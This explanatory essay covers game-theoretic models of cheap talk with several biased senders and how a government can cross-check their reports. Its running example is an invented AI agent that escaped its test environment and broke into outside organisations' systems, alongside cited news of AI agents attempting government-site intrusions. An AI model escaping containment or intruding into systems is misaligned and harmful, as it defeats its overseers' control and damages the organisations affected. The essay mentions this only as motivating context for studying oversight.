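# Cross-checking warnings when several states or firms observe the same hazard

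## One decision-maker, several interested observers

Governments often learn of a danger from parties who have seen it first-hand and who also care what the government does about it. For example, a company and a neighbouring country may both report on an accident at the company's plant, and officials who did not see it must decide how strongly to respond. Economists study such situations with models of strategic communication, in which an informed party chooses what to tell an uninformed one. They use some of these models, with several informed parties, to study whether a decision-maker can learn the truth by comparing reports it cannot check.

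Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision, has left its test environment and entered the systems of several outside organisations. Its developer tells its home government that the event was minor, but the intelligence service of a rival country, which watched the intrusions on its own networks, tells the same government that it was serious. The government has no logs of its own, but it knows that the developer fears an order to shut the model down and that the rival would welcome one.

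The case is invented, but real cases resemble it. 444's *Egy AI-ágens most egy kanadai és egy amerikai kormányzati oldalt akart feltörni* (2026) reports that AI agents tried to break into a Canadian and an American government website. According to the article, the research firm Transluce described failed attacks that it could not confidently tie to OpenAI, while OpenAI referred to reports of its models seeking publicly available information. Yeni Şafak's *India’s cybersecurity agency says AI agents breached its computer systems* reports that organisations in India did not notice that agents had entered their systems, and that the developers reported the intrusions.

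### The model

Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, present a version with two informed parties that closely fits the opening case. The literature calls the true condition of the hazard the state, written θ. Here it is the severity of the incident, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (catastrophic). The developer and the intelligence service are the senders, and both have observed θ. The government is the receiver. It hears their reports and chooses a response y, from 0 (do nothing) to 1 (take the most drastic measure available).

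A fully informed government would match its response, y, to the severity of the hazard, θ. Its loss is the square of the gap between them, (y − θ)², so an error of 0.2 produces four times the loss of an error of 0.1, and overreacting is as bad as underreacting by the same amount. Each sender has a loss of the same form around a different target, (y − θ − b)², where b is the sender's bias. If the severity is 0.40, an intelligence service with an upward bias of 1/9 wants a response of about 0.51, and a developer with a downward bias of the same size wants about 0.29. Both still want a stronger response to a more severe hazard, so they share some common ground with the government. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory that a sender who always wanted the maximum response could tell the government nothing useful in this setting.

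The reports are cheap talk, which means that sending one does not directly lower the sender's payoff or bind anyone, and the receiver cannot check it. The receiver makes no binding promises, so after hearing the reports it revises its beliefs and does what is best for itself. With a squared loss, its best response is the average severity given what it has learned. In the standard example, every severity from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any report arrives, so an uninformed government would choose 0.5 and expect a loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

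An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, such that no party gains by changing only its own. The senders report in the way that serves them best given how the receiver interprets reports, and the receiver interprets reports correctly given how the senders make them. One equilibrium, which game theorists call babbling, always exists but is useless. The receiver ignores all messages because they carry no information, and the senders have no reason to put information into them because the receiver ignores them. At the other extreme is full revelation, an equilibrium in which the receiver always learns the true state.

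### What a single biased sender can convey

If the intelligence service were the only observer, with an upward bias of 1/40, and the government believed every report, the service would report a severity of 0.400 as 0.425 and get exactly the response it wants. But the government knows the bias, so it would subtract 0.025 from the report. The service, knowing that, would add 0.050. Further corrections would not make the reports truthful, because under any rule that turns reports back into exact severities, the service gains by sending the report for a slightly higher severity.

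A sender that would exaggerate slightly on an exact scale can sometimes be honest on a coarser one, where slight exaggeration isn't possible. In an example from Wolitzky, severity takes only the values 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. A sender with a bias of 3/16 who sees 0 will report 1/4, because the response is then 1/16 from its target instead of 3/16. With a bias below 1/8, the same lie would put the response further from the target than the truth would, and honest reporting of all four values is an equilibrium. Honest reporting on a finer scale requires a smaller bias, and on a continuous scale any bias rules out full revelation.

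What remains possible on the continuous scale is the subject of the founding result of this literature. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that in every equilibrium the sender divides the scale into a limited number of ranges and reports, in effect, only which range contains the state. (The original proof contained errors. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, gave a counterexample to some of its steps and a corrected proof, and the theorem stands.)

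The places where one range ends and the next begins, the break points, follow from a condition of indifference. Let one range run from a₀ to a₁ and the next from a₁ to a₂. Since all severities are equally likely, the receiver answers each report with the midpoint of its range. A sender who observes exactly a₁ wants the response a₁ + b, and the two midpoints must lie equally far from that target. If the higher one were closer, a sender who had seen something slightly milder than a₁ would prefer it too and would report the upper range, so the boundary would not hold. Setting the two distances equal gives

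a₂ − a₁ = (a₁ − a₀) + 4b.

Each range is therefore wider than the one below it by four times the bias. For b = 1/40, the difference is 0.1. Four ranges of widths 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 fill the scale exactly, with break points at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The condition holds at 0.3, for example, where the service wants 0.325 and the two responses on offer, 0.20 and 0.45, are both 0.125 away. A fifth range would not fit, because the lowest range would then have zero width.

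The receiver's expected loss is the average variance that remains once it knows which range the state is in. A range of width w leaves a variance of w²/12, and the state falls inside it with probability w, so the loss is the sum of w³/12 over all the ranges. With a bias of 1/40, the loss is 0.0083, a tenth of the loss under babbling. With a bias of 1/9, each range must be 4/9 wider than the last, so only two fit, and they meet at 5/18. The loss is then 0.0332, about four times as high.

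| Upward bias of the only sender | Ranges the receiver can tell apart | Responses | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | every severity | equal to severity | 0 |
| 1/40 | 0–0.1, 0.1–0.3, 0.3–0.6, 0.6–1 | 0.05, 0.20, 0.45, 0.80 | 0.0083 |
| 1/9 | 0–0.28, 0.28–1 | 0.14, 0.64 | 0.0332 |
| 1/4 or more | none | 0.50 | 0.0833 |

The pattern is reversed for the developer, who wants a weaker response. A downward bias of 1/40 puts the break points at 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and a downward bias of 1/9 leaves only one, at about 0.72. The developer's reports are therefore vaguest about mild events and most precise about severe ones. When a developer with the larger bias calls an incident minor, the government learns only that the severity is below about 0.72, and its best response is 0.36, well above what the word "minor" suggests. If the developer calls the incident grave, the government learns that the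 severity is in the top 28 per cent of the scale.

The responses in the table average 0.5 in every row when weighted by how often each occurs, so the sender's upward bias does not fool the receiver into responding more strongly overall. Instead, the bias makes the responses fit the hazard less well, which hurts the sender too. Wolitzky shows that with squared losses, the sender's expected loss equals the receiver's plus b², so before the sender sees anything, both would be better off with more informative reporting. The service would promise to report exactly if it could bind itself to that promise.

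The damage is also large relative to the bias that causes it. If the government could commit to letting the service choose the response, the service would pick θ + b each time. The government would then lose at most b², which is about 0.0006 for a bias of 1/40, compared with 0.0083 when it listens and decides for itself. Wolitzky describes a still better rule, under which the sender chooses freely up to a ceiling. But the receiver in a cheap-talk model can't commit to such rules, and it is hard to picture a government handing its incident response to a rival's intelligence service.

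A bias of 1/40 permits equilibria with one, two, three or four ranges, so it is unclear which to expect. Theorists usually work with the most informative one. Crawford and Sobel defended that choice informally, arguing that both parties prefer it in advance. Wolitzky reports a later argument by Chen, Kartik and Sobel, who ask whether a sender who has seen a severity of zero would like to be able to prove it. With three ranges, the lowest report brings a response of about 0.12. This sender wants 0.025 and would prefer 0 to 0.12, so it would want to prove that nothing had happened. With four ranges, the lowest response is 0.05, and the sender no longer wants to prove it. The argument is reasonable, but it does not guarantee that a real government and a real informant, perhaps dealing with each other for the first time, will arrive at the best understanding available to them. Babbling always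 remains an equilibrium, and Valsecchi (2018) observes in *Learning from Experts* that a receiver who expects only noise will find that expectation fulfilled.

### What a second observer might add

A second observer lets the government check the first report. In the opening case, the developer has a bias of −1/9 and the service has a bias of 1/9. If each reports as though it were the only source, the developer says "minor" for any severity from 0 to 0.72, and the service says "grave" for any severity from 0.28 to 1. Both reports are accurate when the severity is between 0.28 and 0.72, even though they sound contradictory. A government that hears both can therefore place the incident in that range and respond at 0.5.

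This good result depends on neither sender knowing about the other. Suppose the service sees a severity just under 0.28 and knows that the developer will say "minor". If the service were the only sender, it would be almost indifferent between its two reports. Now "grave" leads to a response of 0.5 and the milder report leads to 0.14. The service wants about 0.39, so it will say "grave", which brings the closer response. The old boundary between the two reports no longer holds, and the government can't interpret "grave" as it did before. A theory of cross-checking therefore has to start from the fact that senders who know of each other take each other into account when they report.

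Comparing the reports can still discourage the senders from exaggerating. Both have seen the same incident, so some pairs of reports are incompatible, meaning they could not both arise if each sender had observed the incident perfectly and followed its equilibrium strategy. A sender has no reason to exaggerate if the government's response to an incompatible pair would be worse for that sender than its response to honest reports. Krishna and Morgan find that whether a second report is worth having depends on whether the senders have like biases (both want a stronger response than the government does, or both want a weaker one) or opposed biases (one wants a stronger response and the other a weaker one).

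The order of reporting also matters. Under simultaneous reporting, neither sender knows what the other has said, as when two parties file sealed accounts by the same deadline. Under sequential reporting, the second sender hears the first and can adjust, which is closer to what happens when a developer publishes a statement on Monday and a foreign service briefs the government on Wednesday. Krishna and Morgan study the sequential case, in which the first sender has to predict whether the second will contradict an exaggeration or go along with it.

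All of this applies only to claims that the government cannot verify. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which a sender may withhold information but cannot lie. Grossman and Milgrom began this line of work in 1981. Suppose the developer holds authentic logs that establish the severity beyond dispute, and the government knows this. The government can then treat a refusal to hand them over as a sign of the worst possible incident. A developer who wants a weaker response does better by producing the logs, however bad they are, so a single biased sender reveals everything. This reasoning fails if the developer might plausibly have no logs, because the government could not tell whether a silent developer was withholding them. It also fails if the government cannot tell a complete log from an edited one, because the file is then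 closer to cheap talk.

The first models of cross-checking also assume that every sender observes the state perfectly and that everyone knows every sender's bias. Both assumptions make the government's problem easier than it is in the opening case. The intelligence service may have seen traffic on a few networks and guessed at the rest, and the government may have only a rough idea of how much the developer fears a shutdown or the rival hopes for one. The first assumption matters more, because it means that incompatible reports prove at least one sender has departed from the equilibrium. When observation is imperfect, two senders who both follow the equilibrium can disagree by accident.

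## Two observers who lean the same way

Suppose the intelligence service and a security vendor that sells defences against runaway agents both know exactly how severe the incident was, and both want a stronger response than the government does. The service has a bias of 1/40 and the vendor has a bias of 1/9, so if the severity is 0.40, the service wants a response of 0.425 and the vendor wants about 0.51. Either one alone would give the government only a rough idea of the severity, but together they can give it the exact figure, as long as neither knows what the other has reported.

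### Acting on the lower report

The government asks for both reports at the same time and acts on the lower one. If the service honestly reports 0.40, the vendor can't gain by lying. Reporting 0.51 changes nothing because the lower report is still 0.40, and reporting 0.35 lowers the response to 0.35, which is even further from what the vendor wants. The same is true of the service when the vendor is honest, so neither gains by lying alone, and the government learns the severity in every case. When both senders want a weaker response than the government does, the government acts on the higher report for the same reason.

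The rule holds however large the biases are. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, prove that full revelation is always possible when two perfectly informed senders with like biases report simultaneously. This includes biases of 1/4 or more, at which a single sender would convey nothing.

The government's response to mismatched reports keeps the senders honest. A sender with an upward bias b who has seen a severity θ prefers any response between θ and θ + 2b to a response of θ. Suppose the two reports are 0.40 and 0.50. The severity may be 0.40, with one sender exaggerating, or 0.50, with the other understating. The government can't tell which, so it needs a response that rewards neither lie. A response of 0.40 works because a sender who exaggerated gets the same response that honesty would have brought, and a sender who understated gets a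 lower one.

Doing nothing whenever the two reports differ would also deter lying, and Ambrus and Takahashi use that device in one of their proofs. But a government that followed it would do nothing about a grave incident if one report put the severity at 0.70 and the other at 0.71. Under the lower-report rule, it would respond at 0.70. The lower-report rule is therefore robust in the limited sense that a small discrepancy changes the response only slightly. It is also plausible that the lower report is the more accurate one, because two parties who both want a stronger response have a motive to overstate and none to understate.

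### When one observer hears the other first

Suppose the service reports on Monday and the vendor on Wednesday, after reading the service's report. The severity is again 0.40, and the service reports 0.425. The vendor could correct the figure, but that would lower the response to 0.40 when the vendor wants 0.51. The vendor does better by repeating 0.425, which gives the service exactly the response it wanted. Reversing the order doesn't help. If the vendor reports 0.51 first, the service can still lower the response by reporting less, so it reports 0.425.

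An overreaction of 1/40 would be a minor drawback, but as with a single sender, exact figures stop being informative once the government corrects for the biases. Krishna and Morgan prove that full revelation is impossible when the two observers report one after the other.

Krishna and Morgan's proof uses a stricter definition of equilibrium than the one used for simultaneous reports. If the vendor could commit to telling the truth whatever it heard on Monday, the service would gain nothing by exaggerating, and honest reporting would be an equilibrium in the ordinary sense. But without that commitment, the vendor would not tell the truth after hearing 0.425. Krishna and Morgan therefore look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each party's behaviour must also be its best choice after reports that would not occur in equilibrium.

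The possible responses must also lie some distance apart. If two of the government's available responses differed by less than the smaller bias, then at some severity the lower one would be due but both senders would prefer the higher. The service would send the report for the higher response, and the vendor would go along with it. In this example, any two responses must therefore be at least 1/40 apart, so the government can have only finitely many, and the severity scale again breaks up into ranges.

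### Why the more biased observer adds nothing

The same reasoning limits how fine those ranges can be. At the point where two ranges meet, the less biased sender must not strictly prefer the higher response. If it did, the more biased sender would prefer it too, and just below that point they would both push the report up. For ranges that meet at a₁, with a₀ below and a₂ above, this condition works out as

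a₂ − a₁ ≥ (a₁ − a₀) + 4b,

where b is the smaller of the two biases. A single sender with that bias produces the same formula with an equals sign. Each range must therefore be wider than the one below it by at least as much as if the less biased sender were reporting alone. The expected loss is lowest when the ranges are as even as this condition allows, and the less biased sender already achieves that without help.

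Krishna and Morgan found that adding a second sender who is biased in the same direction as the first, but more strongly, never gives the receiver better information. This holds whichever sender reports first and however far apart their biases are. They kept the conclusion in the 2001 version, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*.

The proof covers only equilibria in which a more severe hazard never brings a weaker response, and others exist. In an example with biases of 11/160 and 3/20, a severity of 0.20 leads to a response of 0.19, while a severity of 0.30 leads to one of about 0.15. The service can't obtain 0.19 at the higher severity, because the more biased sender would contradict it and raise the response to 0.67. This equilibrium doesn't help the receiver either. The receiver's expected loss is about 0.027, compared with 0.022 when it hears only the less biased sender.

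With biases of 1/40 and 1/9, the comparison looks like this.

| Who reports | Where the ranges meet | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once, under the lower-report rule | the government learns every severity | 0 |
| Both, neither aware of the other | 0.10, 0.28, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.0081 |
| The service alone | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.0083 |
| Both in turn, with both reports affecting the response | 0.01, 0.13, 0.34 | 0.0247 |
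| The vendor alone | 0.28 | 0.0332 |

If neither sender knew of the other, the vendor would add one break point, at 5/18, which splits the service's second range and lowers the loss slightly. This gain disappears once they know of each other, because the service would then exaggerate when severity is just under 0.10, much as in the earlier pairing with the developer.

The loss of 0.0247 comes from the best equilibrium with three break points in which both reports matter. The break points are exactly 1/72, 23/180 and 41/120. The service's reports separate the ranges at the two lower points, and the vendor's reports separate them at the highest. There are as many ranges as when the service reports alone, but the top one now runs from 0.34 to 1 instead of from 0.60 to 1.

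To see why, suppose we start from the service's own ranges and let the vendor decide when an incident belongs in the top one. The government responds at 0.45 to the third range and at 0.80 to the fourth. The vendor prefers the 0.80 response once severity passes about 0.51, so it starts calling incidents top-range well below the service's boundary of 0.60. The government learns that the vendor's top warning now covers milder incidents and lowers its response. The vendor then prefers to give that warning at still lower severities, and the boundary falls until the top range is 4/9 wider than the one beneath it. The lower ranges must shrink to fit the remaining space, and each still has to be 0.1 narrower than the one above it. The service's distinctions end up crowded into the bottom third of the scale.

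When the severity is again 0.40, the government responds at 0.45 if the service is its only source and at 0.67 if it also heeds the vendor.

The vendor can also discipline the service in some cases. Krishna and Morgan construct a similar equilibrium with break points at 1/180, 22/180 and 61/180. At a severity of 0.007, the service would prefer the lowest response, about 0.003, to the equilibrium response of 0.064. It does not ask for the lowest response, because the vendor would then disagree and push the response up to 0.23. But this discipline only keeps the lowest boundary below where the service would put it, so the wide ranges above cover more of the scale. The loss is 0.0250, slightly worse than in the equilibrium without this discipline.

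Krishna and Morgan compare the effect to Gresham's law, which says that bad money drives out good. The comparison goes a little too far if it implies that a second voice must do harm, because there is always an equilibrium in which the government ignores the vendor and the loss stays at 0.0083. The harm comes when the parties settle on an equilibrium in which what the vendor says affects the government's decision.

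Before the incident, even the vendor would prefer that the government listen only to the service. The vendor's expected loss is the government's plus the square of the vendor's own bias, or about 0.021 if only the service's report counts and 0.037 if both reports do. After the incident, its preference may change. At a severity of 0.50, the vendor wants a response of 0.61, so it would much rather have the 0.67 that both reports would produce than the 0.45 from the service's report alone. A vendor that had agreed to stay silent would then have a good reason to report.

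### Two firms that play an incident down

The pattern reverses when both observers want a weaker response. Suppose the observers are the agent's developer, with a bias of −1/9, and the cloud provider that hosted the agent, which fears losing a customer and has a bias of −1/40. If they file sealed reports at the same time, the government acts on the more serious one. At a severity of 0.60, the developer would like a response of 0.49, but it gains nothing by reporting 0.49 while the provider reports 0.60.

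If instead the provider publishes its account first and the developer follows two days later, the developer has no reason to correct an understatement. In the reversed version of the equilibrium with a loss of 0.0247, the ranges meet at about 0.66, 0.87 and 0.99. Every incident with a severity below 0.66 produces the same pair of mild accounts and a response of 0.33. An incident of severity 0.60 would get a response of 0.55 if the government listened only to the provider.

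To judge two matching accounts, the government therefore needs to know whether either firm saw the other's account before giving its own. Under the higher-report rule, matching accounts from firms that could not see each other's reports establish the severity. If one firm has read the other's statement, the two would agree anyway because both want a mild response. The government would do better to get the provider's account before the developer says anything in public, and to ask for the developer's account before the developer can read the provider's. If it can't stop one firm from seeing the other's account, it should rely on the provider, which is less biased.

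### How fragile the rule is

Under the lower-report rule, a sender loses nothing by exaggerating. When the severity is 0.40, the service can safely report its own target, 0.425. Compared with honest reporting, this leaves the response unchanged if the vendor reports 0.40 or less, and gives the service a better result if the vendor reports anything higher. Game theorists call honesty weakly dominated here, meaning that another strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Honest reporting is still an equilibrium, but it relies on senders telling the truth when a lie would serve them at least as well.

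Hu and Sobel (2022), in *Getting Permission*, study a related problem and doubt that such equilibria are a sensible prediction. In their model, a manager can carry out a project only if at least one expert supports it, and he picks the project he likes best among those with support. If one expert backs the manager's favourite, the others lose nothing by backing it too, so the manager can get his way even when every expert would prefer something else. In slides on the same work, *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure*, they call the manager's favourite equilibrium "silly". They repeatedly remove weakly dominated strategies until none remain, which leaves the equilibrium outcome that the experts like best and the manager likes least.

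Their model is a close parallel, although it is not cheap talk, because an expert's support has a fixed effect that the manager can't reinterpret. If the government were committed to the lower-report rule and each sender reported its own target, the response would be the lower of the two targets, which is 0.425 at a severity of 0.40. A government that isn't committed to the rule could subtract 1/40, but under the corrected rule the senders would again lose nothing by adding a little more.

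Because exaggeration carries no penalty, the senders' reports must be kept almost completely secret from each other. If there is even a one per cent chance that the vendor will see the service's report before filing its own, the service gains by reporting 0.425. A vendor that sees this report will raise its own too. Otherwise, the vendor's honest 0.40 decides the response, and the service loses nothing.

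The rule also doesn't protect the government if the two observers agree on what to report. Suppose they agree on 0.425. Both get a response closer to what they want, and neither can do better by breaking the agreement, so they don't need to trust each other. The government's potential loss depends on the smaller bias. If that bias is 1/40, a government that took the agreed figure at face value would lose at most about 0.0006, far less than in any of the sequential equilibria. If both biases were 1/4, the loss could reach 0.0625, not much less than the 0.083 it would expect to lose with no information.

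Krishna and Morgan point out that even slight errors in observing the hazard also stop honest reporting from being an equilibrium when the senders report simultaneously. One sender's report will sometimes be higher by accident, and in those cases the other sender gains by exaggerating a little.

Hu and Sobel still find that no sequential procedure does better for the manager than asking everyone at once, although a carefully designed one can do as well. In *Advice from Multiple Experts*, Li analyses an example in which each of two perfectly informed experts knows its own bias but the decision-maker doesn't. Simultaneous reporting transmits information most efficiently in this example, followed by sequential reporting and then by an arrangement in which one expert decides whether to block the other's message.

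The government can apply the rule without knowing the size of the biases, but it has to know their direction. If it acts on the lower report when both firms want a weaker response, either firm can weaken the response on its own. If one firm wants a stronger response and the other wants a weaker one, neither report is safe to act on routinely, because one firm always gains by changing it.

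## Two observers who lean in opposite ways

When the developer and the intelligence service have opposed biases, the government can't safely act on the lower report, the higher report, or the midpoint between them. Suppose the severity is 0.50 and each sender has a bias of 0.1 in its own direction, so the service wants a response of 0.60. If the developer honestly reports 0.50, the service can report 0.70 to move the midpoint to 0.60.

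The government can still learn the severity in many such cases, even when the two observers report simultaneously, but it has to answer small disagreements with a response well outside both reports.

### Responses that deter both senders

Suppose the government believes the two reports whenever they match, but the developer reports a severity of 0.50 and the service reports 0.55. If one of them is honest, either the severity is 0.55 and the developer is understating it, or the severity is 0.50 and the service is exaggerating it. In the first case, the developer wants a response of 0.45. An honest report would have led to a response of 0.55, so the developer gains from lying if the response falls between 0.35 and 0.55. In the second case, the service wants 0.60, so it gains from exaggerating if the response falls between 0.50 and 0.70.

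As when both observers lean the same way, the response must not reward either lie, so it has to be 0.35 or less, or 0.70 or more.

The same reasoning works for any pair of reports. Let d be the size of the developer's downward bias and u the size of the service's upward bias. Let p be the developer's report and q the service's, with p below q. A response y deters both lies if it satisfies one of these conditions:

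y ≤ p and y ≤ q − 2d,

y ≥ q and y ≥ p + 2u,

p + 2u ≤ y ≤ q − 2d.

The last condition can hold only if the reports are at least 2(d + u) apart, which is 0.40 in this example. If the developer reports 0.30 and the service 0.80, any response from 0.50 to 0.60 deters both, and the government can choose the midpoint. Large disagreements are therefore easier to handle than small ones. If the government compromises, a small lie moves the response closer to the sender's target, but a large lie moves it past the target.

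A higher figure from the developer also poses no difficulty. If the developer reports 0.55 and the service reports 0.50, whichever one lied acted against its own interest, and any response from 0.50 to 0.55 deters both from lying.

### The limit on the combined biases

The government can carry out these responses only if they lie on the scale. A low response requires q to be at least 2d, since y can't be negative. A high response requires p to be no more than 1 − 2u. Now take two reports that are very close together, so that no compromise between them is available. If both lie below 2d and above 1 − 2u, no response deters both senders. Such reports exist whenever 1 − 2u is less than 2d, which is the same as saying that

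d + u > 1/2.

Full revelation is an equilibrium exactly when the biases add up to one half or less, because only then does every pair of reports have a deterrent response. With biases of 0.3 each, deterring reports of 0.50 and 0.55 would take a response of at most −0.05 or at least 1.10, and neither is available. The biases of 1/9 each in the opening case are well within the limit. Biases of 0.45 and 0.05 would also meet it, because only the sum matters. The limit does not apply to two senders biased in the same direction.

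Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that on a scale from −W to W, full revelation fails if and only if the two biases add up to more than W. A scale of length 1 has W = 1/2, so his result agrees with the one derived here. Ambrus and Takahashi extended the deterrence test to hazards with several dimensions. They also showed that when full revelation fails, the scale has two regions such that, in every equilibrium, the response misses the severity by more than some fixed margin throughout at least one of them.

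The limit tightens if the government can't use the whole scale. Suppose the law forbids any response above 0.6. A high deterrent response then requires p to be at most 0.6 − 2u, and the biases can total at most 0.3. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, study such restrictions, which may come from budgets, laws or what is physically possible in the time available. Forbidding a response can do harm even if the government would never want to use it after honest reports, because the senders were honest partly to avoid it.

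### Would the government respond that way?

Because the government can't bind itself in advance, it will respond at 0.35 to reports of 0.50 and 0.55 only if it expects the severity to be 0.35 on average. But if the severity were 0.35, both senders would have overstated it, even though the developer would have wanted a response of only 0.25. A response of 0.70 is just as strange, because if the severity were 0.70, the service would have reported 0.55 despite wanting a response of 0.80.

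Perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows such beliefs because it barely restricts what the government may conclude from incompatible reports. But the government would more naturally conclude that one sender is honest, or that both are nearly right. It would then respond somewhere between 0.50 and 0.55, which would reward a lie.

In Battaglini's example, the government chooses the response at one end of the scale whenever the reports differ in the suspicious direction. With biases of 0.1 and reports of 0.50 and 0.55, his rule would have the government do nothing. Battaglini calls the supporting beliefs ad hoc and doesn't claim that any of these equilibria is plausible. He also shows that honest reporting breaks down if each sender has even a tiny chance of mistaking the severity, because the government must then take honest error seriously as a cause of disagreement.

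The problem remains even when the reports are very close. If the developer reports 0.500 and the service 0.501, the government still has to respond at 0.301 or less, or at 0.700 or more. Full revelation under simultaneous reporting is therefore never robust when the biases are opposed on a single scale, where robust means that a small discrepancy causes only a small change in the response.

Meyer and colleagues prove a more hopeful result for a receiver who doesn't know how large the biases are, when they could be of any size. In that setting, a robust fully revealing equilibrium exists whenever a fully revealing one does. This doesn't help the government here, because full revelation is impossible on a single bounded scale when the biases are opposed and could be of any size.

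Whether beliefs are plausible also seems to matter to people who play such games. Lai, Lim and Wang found in laboratory experiments that participants played a fully revealing equilibrium less often when it depended on implausible beliefs.

The deterrent responses have two advantages over the lower-report rule for like biases. A sender can lose a great deal by exaggerating, whereas under that rule it loses nothing. The senders also have nothing to gain from agreeing on a false figure, because any response above the true severity is worse for the developer than an accurate one, and any response below it is worse for the service. But the threat is also dangerous for the government. If the severity is 0.50 and the government does nothing, its loss is 0.25, three times what it would expect to lose by ignoring both reports.

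### When the service can object

Suppose instead that the developer reports first and the service may then object. Krishna and Morgan prove that sequential reporting can't produce full revelation, whether the senders' biases are alike or opposed. But they also show that the government can learn a good deal from two opposed senders who take turns, even if it would learn nothing from consulting either one alone.

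Suppose the service has a bias of 1/4, which is enough to make it useless as the only source. In this equilibrium, the developer reports a severity. If the service accepts the figure, the government responds at that level. If the service objects, it can obtain any response that exceeds the developer's figure by at least 1/2, which is twice the service's bias.

Suppose the severity is 0.30 and the developer says so. The service wants 0.55. If it accepts, the response is 0.30, which is 0.25 too low for it. The mildest response it can get by objecting is 0.80, which is 0.25 too high. It gains nothing by objecting, so it accepts.

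Suppose the developer reports 0.20 instead. The service can accept 0.20, which is 0.35 below its target, or object and get 0.70, which is only 0.15 above it. It objects, and the developer ends up with 0.70 rather than the 0.30 an honest report would have brought. A larger understatement doesn't help the developer. If the severity is 0.45 and the developer reports 0.05, the service can ask for exactly the 0.70 it wants. Overstating doesn't help either, because the service accepts a figure that is too high. The developer therefore reports honestly.

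This works only if the scale leaves enough room above the developer's figure for the response to an objection. If the developer reports 0.60, an objection would have to bring a response of 1.10, which is above the maximum of 1. When the severity is above 1/2, the developer therefore reports only that it is in the upper half, and the government responds at 0.75 whatever the service says. A developer that sees 0.60 would not benefit from reporting 0.45, because the service would object and the response would be 0.95.

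The government learns every severity below 1/2 exactly. The upper half remains a single range of width 1/2, so the expected loss is (1/2)³/12, or about 0.010. If the service were the government's only source, the expected loss would be 0.083.

For any upward bias u below 1/2, the government learns every severity up to 1 − 2u. In the opening case, where each sender has a bias of 1/9, it learns every severity below 7/9. The expected loss is about 0.0009, compared with 0.033 from either sender alone.

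This calculation does not depend on the size of the developer's bias. Every lie the developer could tell brings a stronger response than an honest report would, which a developer that wants a weaker response dislikes. Even a developer that always wanted the weakest possible response would report honestly here, though it would be worthless as the only source.

The government still has to commit to a strong response to an objection that should never happen. If the developer reports 0.40 and the service has a bias of 1/4, the government must respond to an objection with at least 0.90. If it responded with 0.70, as it would if it took the objection to mean only that the severity was somewhere above 0.40, the service would object to honest reports too, because it wants 0.65 when the severity is 0.40. With a bias of 1/9, the response needs to be only 0.62, so 0.70 is enough to prevent groundless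 objections. It isn't enough to keep the developer honest, though, because the developer could report an incident of severity 0.90 as 0.40 and get a response of 0.70. The service must also be able to ask for a stronger response when the incident is worse.

These beliefs are less far-fetched than the ones needed for simultaneous reports. When the service objects, the government at least moves in the direction the service urges. It doesn't have to conclude that the severity lies outside everything it has been told.

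The service can instead report first, with the developer allowed to object that the figure is too high. The government then learns the severity of every incident above 2d but can't tell the milder ones apart. In this equilibrium, only the last speaker's bias matters, so the government should hear the more biased party first and let the less biased one object. If the two are equally biased, the expected loss is the same in either order, but a government that cares most about grading severe incidents correctly should let the developer speak last. The model doesn't capture this preference because it gives an error of 0.1 the same weight everywhere on the scale.

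### Extremists

Giving a sender the right to object achieves nothing if its bias is too large. Krishna and Morgan call such a sender an extremist, which on this scale means a bias of at least 1/2. A service with a bias of 1/2 wants a response of 0.5 to an incident that did no harm, so it is indifferent between the correct response and the most drastic one. At every higher severity, it strictly prefers the most drastic response.

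If an extremist service speaks last, the government has no way to discourage groundless objections. To keep the service from objecting to an honest report of θ, an objection would have to bring a response of at least θ + 2u, which is at least θ + 1 and therefore off the scale except when severity is zero. If objections affect the government's response, the service will object whether or not the developer told the truth. The government therefore ignores the service and relies on the developer alone. Krishna and Morgan conclude that consulting a second sender brings no benefit if that sender is an extremist who speaks last.

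The same extremist can be useful if it speaks first. Suppose the developer has a bias of 1/9 and the service has a bias of 0.6. If the service speaks last, the government can do no better than listen to the developer alone, and its expected loss is 0.033. If the service speaks first and the developer may object, the government learns every severity above 2/9, and its expected loss is about 0.0009. The service has to name a figure that the developer won't dispute, and the developer is moderate enough to dispute only figures that are too high.

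If both senders are extremists, neither can check the other. The last to speak adds no information, which leaves only the first, who is too biased to convey any. Krishna and Morgan (1999) describe this result in terms of a leader choosing advisers and conclude that a cabinet of extremists has no value.

Hearing the strongest advocate on each side, as is often recommended, helps a decision-maker only if at least one of the advocates would rather concede a correct figure than provoke an extreme response. An advocate who would always prefer the extreme response has no reason to concede anything.

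Simultaneous reporting doesn't solve the problem, because one extremist's bias alone uses up the combined limit of one half. Any opposing bias, however small, then makes full revelation impossible.

### A round of rebuttal

When the developer speaks first and the service last, the government can't distinguish the most severe incidents because there isn't enough room at the top of the scale to punish a false objection. There is plenty of room lower down, and the 2001 version of *A Model of Expertise* uses it by letting the first sender reply. It finds that a round of rebuttal can produce full revelation when the biases are opposed.

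One arrangement that achieves this, with biases of 0.1 each, divides the severity scale at 0.5. If the severity is below 0.5, the developer reports the figure, and the service may accept it or obtain any response at least 0.2 higher. If the severity is 0.5 or more, the developer reports only that it is in this range, and the service reports the figure. The developer may then accept it or obtain any response at least 0.2 lower.

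Suppose the severity is 0.85 and the service names 0.85. The developer wants a response of 0.75, which is 0.10 lower. If it rebuts, the closest response it can get is 0.65, which is also 0.10 away from what it wants, so it accepts and the government responds correctly. If the service had named 0.95 instead, the developer would have rebutted and obtained 0.75, a weaker response than the service would have got by being honest.

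The developer might also misuse the rebuttal by claiming that a mild incident belongs in the upper half. To prevent this, the government adopts any figure below 0.5 that the service names at that stage and allows no rebuttal. At a severity of 0.30, the service would name 0.40, and the developer would do worse than if it had reported honestly.

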